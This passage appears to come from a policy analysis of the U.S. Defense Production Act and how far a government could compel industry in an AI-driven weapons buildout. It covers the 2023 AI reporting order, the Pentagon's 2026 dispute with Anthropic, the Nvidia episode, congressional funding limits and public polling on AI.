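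The Government Accountability Office's findings give the defenders some support, at least for military goods. By November 2024 the Pentagon had completed 85 investments. One company funded to make an engine part said that finding a source would otherwise have taken more than twice as long. Companies contributed about 28 percent of the cost of the Pentagon's projects, which suggests that many of them expected the new capacity to be profitable. But one firm that had expanded to make swabs for COVID-19 tests closed a site in late 2023, when demand collapsed.

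Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different goods. But the critics' evidence also implies a problem for an AI buildout beyond the legal definition of national defense. If the Act pays for whatever the current president favors, companies will expect the next president to stop the payments. The first heat pump awards came 14 months before a change of administration, and the new administration had other priorities. The drone plant in the earlier example needed four years of full orders to recover its cost, so its investors would want a contract that survived an election, which a presidential finding can't give them.

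### Rationing, bans and seizure

There are far fewer examples of the fourth grade, allocation and bans on civilian production. The seven agencies that the auditors reviewed issued only one allocation order between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, compared with 2.5 million priority ratings. The government issued that order in April 2020 to stop companies from hoarding or exporting masks and other protective equipment. Officials used it to make two American companies sell their imported masks to the health department. It was the first allocation order used for finished products, and it expired in June 2021.

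The mask order forced firms to sell in peacetime, so it is a precedent for taking scarce goods without a war. A chip distributor with a large stock of processors would be in a similar position to the mask importers. But the order was issued while thousands of people were dying, covered small amounts, and did not stop any firm from making anything.

In his formula determination, Biden made the findings that section 101(b) requires, and his health secretary had the power to control distribution, but the auditors recorded no allocation order for formula. The need to make those findings was evidently not what held the government back. Officials may have thought that allocation would be unpopular, or that priority orders and imports would be enough.

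The Sable order includes the word "allocation" and falls within the fourth grade in form. In the long run, the order may matter most for the Justice Department's theory behind it. Dodge and Tucker quote the claim that the power to allocate services includes "the authority to compel production, not just to allocate materials that already exist". On that reading, a president could perhaps order a car maker to run a drone line. They also quote a 1950 Senate report, which explained that the new powers could reduce the production of any item or divert an industry from one product to another. The report's explanation fairly describes what Donald Nelson did to the car makers in 1942, and would support a president who wanted to do the same.

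Judge Gee's reading would make this harder, because it treats the priority power as a way of ranking contracts. The government could avoid part of the problem by signing a contract for drones first, but it would still face a factory owner who, unlike Sable, wanted to make something else.

The Act has rarely been used against unwilling firms in recent years. A better example comes from California's energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, when six natural gas suppliers threatened to stop selling to PG&E, a utility in financial trouble. The Clinton administration used the Act to require 27 suppliers to keep delivering on terms they had already agreed to. This forced the suppliers to bear a real risk of not being paid, in peacetime, but did not require them to change what they sold.

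Since 2022, the government has not used the Act to seize a plant, impose general price controls, ban a civilian product or ask households to go without goods so that the military could have more. Biden used it when parents couldn't find infant formula, and Trump used it when drivers were complaining about the price of gasoline. Both uses were meant to increase the supply of something consumers wanted, whereas a ban on new cars to free parts for drones would reduce it.

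## Attempts to use the Act on AI companies

Federal officials have turned to the Defense Production Act several times in dealing with AI companies, but never to build weapons with AI's help. President Biden issued the only order, in 2023, to make developers report on their models. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to change the terms on which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, served the military. In November the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using it to pressure the chip maker Nvidia, which the Pentagon denies.

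### The 2023 reporting order

Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, relied on the Act's Title VII power to demand information. It required companies that trained the largest models to report on their training runs, who held the finished models, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave.

The government's stated reason was safety. White House adviser Ben Buchanan said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard, so officials would have had trouble comparing the results.

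Critics objected that requiring these reports was regulation and had little to do with production. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) pointed out that the president may demand information only to administer or enforce the Act, or to study how well industry can support national defense. She argued that AI was not in short supply and that the reports would mostly help officials write future rules.

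Buchanan's explanation supports her, since checking products before their public release is a regulator's job. But her point about supply is weaker, because section 705 doesn't require a shortage. The government could also have answered that it can't judge what AI might contribute to defense without knowing which firms can train the most capable models.

Mehra thinks a president could lawfully use the Act on AI by showing a direct connection to defense capability, a specific threat and a tangible need, and that general worries about technological competition are not enough. By that standard, a president could not demand information from AI companies just by citing a lead over China, but could require developers to test whether their models can defend military networks. Her standard is stricter than recent practice, and she also thinks Biden's infant formula order went beyond the Act.

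President Trump repealed the AI order at the start of his second term, which left the legal argument unsettled. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed a bill that would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The bill would avoid a strained reading of the Act, but it would not cover developers that don't sell to the military.

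### What Hegseth demanded of Anthropic

Anthropic was already a major military supplier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Pentagon's current name for itself) that it was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails* reports that the company had a $200 million contract. In signing it, the Pentagon agreed not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

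In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum gave the department 180 days to put the phrase "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. Anthropic refused. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until February 27 to agree. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Act to use its software without the company's consent.

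It was never entirely clear what an order would have said. The Associated Press explainer *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) described two possibilities. The Pentagon might make Anthropic remove the limits from its contract, or make it adapt the model itself to work without built-in safety limits, a difference that matters a great deal legally.

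Amodei refused on February 26. He called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, with a six-month transition. The Pentagon "ultimately did not invoke" the Act, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026).

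The government relied on procurement law instead, and the courts have split over it. Hegseth used two statutes that let the government exclude risky suppliers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a court order describing his formal March 3 determination under one of them. Lawfare covered the separate California case over the other. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in that case in August and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

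On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the March 3 determination. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Judge Lin's ruling against the parallel designation remained in effect.

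The government's case is stronger than the contradiction suggests. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military can't plan properly if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over its lawful uses. When a product is both essential and unreliable, the buyer has reason to compel the supplier and also to replace it. The threat to invoke the Act is much harder to reconcile with Trump's claim, three days later, that the government did not need Anthropic's technology at all.

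### What the Act could make a developer do

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), written during the standoff, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein examined the demands the government might make under Title I. He thought Biden's order helped the government a little, because it weakened a developer's argument that the Act doesn't cover AI. But whether a demand was lawful would depend on what the government demanded.

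An ordinary priority order, which Rozenshtein calls queue-jumping, is the easiest demand to defend. Agencies already use such orders for software and computing services. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 copies of its best model at once, and its customers are using all of them. A priority order for 20,000 copies to design drones would leave 80,000 for everyone else. Such an order might be enough for a government that wanted AI to speed up weapons design, as long as the developer allowed that use.

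Making a company accept a new kind of contract is harder to justify. Some agencies read section 101(a) as covering products a company doesn't normally make. But Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who thinks Congress would have to say so clearly. The broad allocation power is also largely untested.

Rozenshtein thought the most likely demand was for Claude without the limits in the contract. The government's best argument is that the Pentagon would be getting the same model and changing only the terms of sale. The regulations let a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can overrule the supplier. The government could also rely on the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary.

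Anthropic's best argument is that the limits are part of the service. It offers nobody Claude without them, so the Pentagon would be demanding a product that doesn't exist. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leaned slightly toward the government because the Act's allocation language is so broad. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also negotiated the limits in a contract, which makes them look more like terms of sale than features of a product.

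Joel Dodge, who wants to keep the Act as a tool of industrial policy, expected the government to lose. He told Grantham-Philips that officials had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

Forced retraining would be the hardest demand to defend. If the government made Anthropic train its safety limits out of Claude, the result would look much more like a new product. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes the "development" of critical technology. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a judge in New York refused to order it. The FBI had only a general procedural statute, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case under the Act. A court might still be reluctant to make a company build something it fundamentally opposes.

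Retraining also raises a free speech question. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove the limits could force it to express values it rejects. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They studied restrictions on research and on releasing models, so their conclusion is only a rough guide to how courts would treat an order to change a model.

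There is also a practical obstacle to using the Act on AI companies, because retraining a model depends on a small number of specialists, who can resign. An army that seizes a car plant, by contrast, gets the machines even if the owner objects.

If Anthropic had received an order, Bullock expected it to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court for a temporary block. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. The government might therefore have been able to use Claude on its own terms briefly, even if it eventually lost the case.

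### The threat as a tool

Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Baker had similarly argued that having the Act's authority available can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result" without an order.

The attempt to use the Act on Anthropic failed, and its effect on other companies is unclear. Several leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by then, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work as well. They may have accepted because they had fewer objections, rather than because of the Act.

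OpenAI announced a classified contract the day after Hegseth's designation. It said it had kept limits much like Anthropic's, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use". If so, OpenAI gave the Pentagon most of what it wanted, though not necessarily because it feared compulsion. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies what the government was willing to do to them.

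The threats also went further than the eventual legal action. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, which provide its computing capacity. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026) that the official letter covered only customers' use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

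Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports that a committee rejected Representative Sam Liccardo's proposal to amend the Act to stop agencies from retaliating against AI suppliers. One opponent said the House hadn't yet worked out its position on AI.

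### What set it off

The dispute began over who would decide how the military could use a product it had already bought. Hegseth's January memorandum referred to an AI arms race, but he didn't base the threat on any finding that the United States was ahead of China or about to fall behind. The episode is therefore weak evidence that an AI lead would trigger production powers.

The episode is better evidence about whether it would take an attack for officials to turn to these powers. Hegseth made the threat four days before the war with Iran began, so a senior official was willing to threaten compulsion while the country was still at peace. But he may have known that war was close, and he didn't follow through. Courts may also be less accommodating in peacetime. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it stressed that it was being asked to intervene "during an active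 military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Even on an expedited schedule, the appeals court decided the case almost seven months after Hegseth's announcement. That is about the average length of the American lead since 2023. If a government tried to use such a lead by compelling an unwilling developer, the lead could end before the litigation did. Banning the developer would be worse, because the government would give up some of the AI that put it ahead.

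The administration treated weapons makers more gently, as companies need little forcing to make more missiles if they already want to. *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes Trump's June 2026 finding on munitions, in which he wrote that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Those words match the test in section 708 for voluntary agreements.

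### Nvidia and the supply of computing

The most recent episode comes closest to using the Act because of the AI race, but the evidence for it is thin. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, after a personal scandal, and the company brought him back 11 days later. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) describes the Washington Post's report that Hegseth and other officials had considered using the Act as leverage over the board. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter, but the Pentagon said the discussions "never happened".

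The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the Act doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive. An unnamed official said the idea was that the government could "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which would have reduced its profits.

Cook reports that the administration feared Huang's absence would hurt the United States in its technology race with China. If the Post's account is right, officials considered using the Act because they feared losing a lead. But their aim was to keep an executive in his job, and military production was only the threatened penalty. Trump said he had persuaded the board himself, so they may not have needed the threat.

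A priority order for chips could still be lawful if the military really needed them, but an order meant to punish the board would be easier to challenge. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin concluded from officials' statements that they wanted to make "a public example" of the company.

Priority for new chips would also be much less drastic than taking over companies' existing data centers, as the government does in *AI 2027*. The Nvidia idea is the closest officials have reportedly come to using the Act to direct computing capacity, and no such order had followed by early December 2026.

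## What political agreement a buildout would need

A president can put a drone contract ahead of other customers' orders without anyone's approval, but only Congress can provide the money to pay for the drones. Companies can speed up the work or take the government to court, and voters can punish a president for the shortages. The milder powers mostly need less agreement, except that public money, the second grade, needs a majority in both houses of Congress, while a priority order, the third grade, needs only an official's signature.

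An impatient administration could find it easier to compel firms than to pay them. But the government still has to pay for what it buys under a priority order, so the Pentagon can't place many such orders for a new weapon without money for production.

### Where the money stops

In September 2026, a stopgap law both extended the Defense Production Act and stopped the Pentagon from starting new production. The law funded the government until December 11, mostly at fiscal 2026 levels. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Pentagon could not begin making anything that Congress had not funded for production in fiscal 2026 or earlier, or raise production rates beyond what the 2026 money would sustain.

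The staff summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* lists the ban among the standard provisions of a stopgap spending bill, so lawmakers weren't passing judgment on drones or AI. The ban would still have delayed an AI-driven buildout.

Suppose that on October 1 an AI system had produced a far better drone design than any rival's. The president could have signed the necessary findings that day and given the contract a DX rating, the highest priority. But the Pentagon could not have used money from the stopgap to produce the drone for 72 days. If Congress then passed another stopgap on the same terms until March 19, 2027, the date House leaders proposed in December, the wait would grow to 170 days, or about five and a half months of a seven-month lead.

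Congress can make exceptions. GovConWire lists exceptions of up to $2.85 billion for national security systems and $566.5 million for submarine cost increases. A new drone would have to compete for an exception with projects that already have powerful sponsors. In November the White House was seeking exceptions for its Golden Dome missile defense system and a new battleship, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Breaking Defense. The Pentagon's plans to make more munitions were also at risk without exceptions.

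The ban covered only money from the stopgap. The president could still have used the $1 billion that Congress put into the Act's fund in 2025, but by late October the energy projects that Roll Call lists accounted for up to $592 million of it. The other $408 million would have paid for at most one of the $400 million drone plants in the earlier example.

Larger sums depend on a full-year budget. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in 2025 that Congress typically gave the Act's fund $50 million to $70 million a year from 2014 to 2020. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 is more than 400 times the top of that range.

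Senators seem willing to pay for weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the president requested for munitions, drones, missile defense, ships and other priorities. The bill's total is almost the same as the request, so the committee apparently made room by spending less elsewhere. The committee cites the threat from China and other adversaries, technological change in warfare, and the thin stocks of munitions that military operations in 2026 exposed. The war with Iran contributed to this support, so it is hard to say how much Congress would pay because of an AI lead.

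President Trump wanted $1.5 trillion for the military, including $350 billion from a separate Republican bill. That bill won't happen after the Republicans' losses in the November midterms, according to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026). White House budget director Russ Vought still hoped to reach the total in "two chunks", the first possibly with Democratic votes. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the total unrealistic. A president who wanted a large buildout in 2027 would probably need votes from both parties.

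### The December deadline

As of December 8, three days before government funding and the Act were due to expire, the House and Senate had not agreed on a plan. Senate leaders were preparing a large package that could include the annual defense policy bill and a farm bill. House leaders had unveiled a narrower, short-term bill (CBS News, *House unveils short-term funding bill to avoid shutdown*, 2026). Missing the deadline would cause the third funding lapse of the year (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

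Much of the disagreement was about Iran. The Pentagon's comptroller, Jay Hurst, said the department needed $45 billion for munitions. Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, led a proposal to fund munitions but forbid spending on offensive operations against Iran unless Congress approved them. Rosenberg reports that many Republicans were open to such a compromise, though some disliked the details and the White House had not clearly accepted it.

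Lawmakers can evidently support making weapons while opposing the war that used them up. They might offer a similar bargain to a president who asked for drones because of an AI lead, funding the factories but limiting how the military could use the drones. That might be acceptable if the president aimed to deter China, but much less so if the president wanted to use the drones without restrictions.

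### Three lopsided votes

Recent votes make the Act look very popular. In April 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 to send H.R. 7688, the proposed five-year renewal, to the full House. In August the Senate voted 90 to 6 for the stopgap extension, and the House passed it on September 1 by 370 to 48.

Of these, only the committee vote was mainly about the Act. Even there, members could support the bill for opposite reasons, because it would make the civilian market harder to control and factories easier to finance. As of mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

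The votes on the stopgap are weaker evidence. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, the extension is one sentence that changes a date, placed between provisions on food aid and chemical safety fees. Most members were probably voting to avoid a shutdown two months before an election. The votes against it are equally weak evidence, because the opponents, who included 19 Republicans and 29 Democrats (Santaliz, 2026, *House clears government shutdown threat before midterms*), could have been objecting to any part of the government's budget.

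A short extension can appeal even to the Act's critics because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, it gives members more time to debate changes. Congress also used a stopgap to revive the Act in November 2025, after a lapse of about six weeks. That law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025), ended a shutdown and carried several other bills.

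None of these votes was on whether an AI lead would justify ordering factories to make weapons. A member could want every president to have the Act's powers in a war or a pandemic and still refuse to fund a weapons buildout justified by an AI lead.

### Complaints from both parties

At a June 2025 hearing, published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025), the Republican chairman, Warren Davidson, doubted that infant formula and heat pumps were proper uses of the Act. But he also complained that agencies had made only one direct loan and no loan guarantees under it from 2018 to 2024, and he wanted the government to prepare for emergencies instead of reacting to them. He thought it made sense that nearly all priority ratings were for military goods. He objected more to some uses of the Act than to the powers it grants, so he might well have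 accepted priority orders for an AI-designed missile.

Democrats were more worried about who would use the powers. Maxine Waters accused Trump of abusing other emergency laws. She asked whether he could use the Act to seize Elon Musk's companies, as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon had urged while Trump and Musk were quarreling. Adam Levin of the Congressional Research Service replied that the president could not.

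Waters also asked whether a president could force unwanted contracts on a firm whose chief executive had criticized the president's trade policy. Levin said that firms must accept priority-rated contracts, with some exemptions. Eight months later, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened Anthropic, which made Waters's scenario seem more plausible.

Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, came closest to asking for an AI buildout. He wanted the Act to help reopen or build coal and gas plants to power data centers, and asked whether it could bypass permits. Levin said the Act did not specifically address permits, and that its limited funds made it better at getting something started than at creating or reviving an industry.

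Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, defended Biden's spending on clean energy but agreed with Republicans that Congress has a habit of asking the executive branch to solve a problem and then complaining that it abuses the power Congress gave it. He wanted the Act to put energy consumers ahead of energy producers. An AI buildout would raise a similar conflict among households, data centers and weapons plants over electricity, and the Act leaves the president to settle it.

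During the pandemic, by contrast, some members urged the first Trump administration to use the Act sooner, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members seem to accept forceful measures when they share the goal and trust the person in charge, and by late 2026 there was little trust. Democratic senators had already warned that threatening Anthropic would break the consensus behind the Act. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. A president would have to ask many of the same lawmakers to fund factories for several years.

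### Companies that would have to wait

Businesses have mixed feelings about the Act. The Conference Board says that funding under the Act can help firms invest in risky technologies, but that government orders can conflict with existing contracts and strain relations with established customers. The Act protects firms from lawsuits, but they can still lose those customers. Firms may also fear a public backlash if they can't or won't do what the government asks.

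Casten, who worked in the energy industry for 20 years, quoted a saying that "everybody wants to be the third owner of a power plant". The builder pays the full construction cost, and later owners may buy the plant for much less. A drone plant whose design might soon be obsolete could be even worse for its first owner, so companies would probably ask the government to own it or at least pay for it.

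The strongest corporate opposition might come from the AI companies. If the Army took electrical transformers meant for data centers, the firms whose models had created the lead would be among the customers who had to wait. They could lobby Congress or cooperate less with the Pentagon, which would need their models to design the weapons. Roosevelt had an easier task because he needed the car makers' engineers but no special help from the people waiting to buy cars.

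### A public that wants AI to slow down

A buildout justified by AI would face a skeptical public from the start. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly.

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports that result and finds more negative than positive views in each of the five surveys it compares.

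These polls are bad news for a president who wants people to make sacrifices so that AI can advance faster. They are less clear about sacrifices for weapons. A person who thinks AI is dangerous may be especially afraid of China having the most powerful version, and may want the United States to keep its lead even while wishing everyone would slow down. The same person might support defenses against Chinese drones and oppose another data center nearby.

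A poll would better measure public support for a buildout if it asked whether people would wait an extra year for a new car so that the military could build AI-designed drones before China did. General questions about AI or China leave out such sacrifices. In 1941, it was easier to win support for arms than for the sacrifices they required.

Opposition to data centers could help a buildout, but it would hinder one that needed more computing capacity to keep the lead. After the midterms, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. A president could try to override local resistance with an order like the one for Sable's pipeline, but that would turn a dispute over land and electricity into one about federal power.

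The same opposition to data centers might help weapons plants. Fewer voters would object to an electrical transformer going to the Army instead of a data center than to being unable to buy a car. Making data centers wait is probably among the least unpopular compulsory measures a president might consider.

### Events short of an attack

An event other than an attack on the United States might persuade enough people to support a buildout. The table gives a rough judgment of how far the government could go in response to each of four events, on a scale of information demands (1), public money (2), priority orders (3) and allocation (4).

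| Event | Grades it could plausibly support | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's visible leap in AI | 1 to 3, mostly for chips, power and data centers | People who want AI to slow down; towns near new data centers |
| A major cyberattack using AI | 1 to 3, mostly for defenses and replacement equipment | Privacy advocates; firms that don't want to disclose their weaknesses |
| A blockade of Taiwan | 1 to 4, with allocation of chips | Car makers; data center owners; opponents of a war with China |
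| A public intelligence finding | 1 and 2, with 3 for a few weapons | People who doubt the evidence or the president; opponents of higher spending |

Sputnik is the nearest precedent for a rival's leap in AI, and it led to money and priority orders but no controls on civilian goods. To have a similar effect, a leap would have to be something ordinary people could see, such as a demonstration of drones that no American system could stop. A higher score on a technical test would not be enough. A leap would also mean that the United States had lost some or all of its lead, so the government would be trying to catch up. Polls suggest that many voters would prefer to negotiate a slowdown with China.

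Companies already want some of the mildest measures against cyberattacks. A 2015 law gives firms legal protection when they share information about cyber threats, and like the Defense Production Act, it was due to expire on December 11. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protection through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

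If attackers wrecked power equipment, few people would object to priority orders for replacements, but those orders would not involve building drones or tanks. If the attackers were criminals, there would be no enemy country to arm against, and the public might demand stricter controls on AI models instead. If a foreign government had killed Americans, many people would call it an attack, and the case would no longer show what a country does when it has not been attacked.

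**A blockade of Taiwan** could take the government furthest, because it would cut off most of the world's advanced chips. The president could easily find that chips were scarce and essential to national defense, and car makers would be short of them whether or not the government intervened. The loss of Asian rubber had a similar effect in 1942. Congress would probably fund missiles and drones, and officials might reserve the remaining chips for the military and other essential users.

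The fifth grade would still be difficult, because the legal barriers to price controls and plant seizures would remain. A blockade would also be a use of force that Americans might expect to be drawn into. If it led to rationing, that would support the view that governments go that far only when violence has begun or seems near. The AI lead could even become a reason for restraint, since American AI companies could not use the chips that went into missiles.

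The president might announce an intelligence finding, for example that China had begun mass-producing weapons designed by AI. In 1955 a secret forecast was enough for Eisenhower to give ballistic missiles the highest priority, so a president would not need public agreement to do the same for a few weapons. Publicity would matter more for persuading Congress to pay.

Skeptics could cite the missile gap as an alarming estimate that turned out to be wrong. An announcement by the president's officials might convince few Democrats unless their leaders had seen the evidence and agreed with it. Showing those leaders the evidence in private would be safer for the government's sources, but the public would have to take the leaders' word for it.

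The government could also end up using a higher grade than any of these events would support at first. This happened in 1941 and 1951, when military orders created shortages that led to allocation. If a Chinese leap led Congress to fund drones and more data centers at the same time, both would need transformers. While the Act was in force, the president could decide who got them without another vote, even if many of the lawmakers who approved the spending would have refused to approve rationing.
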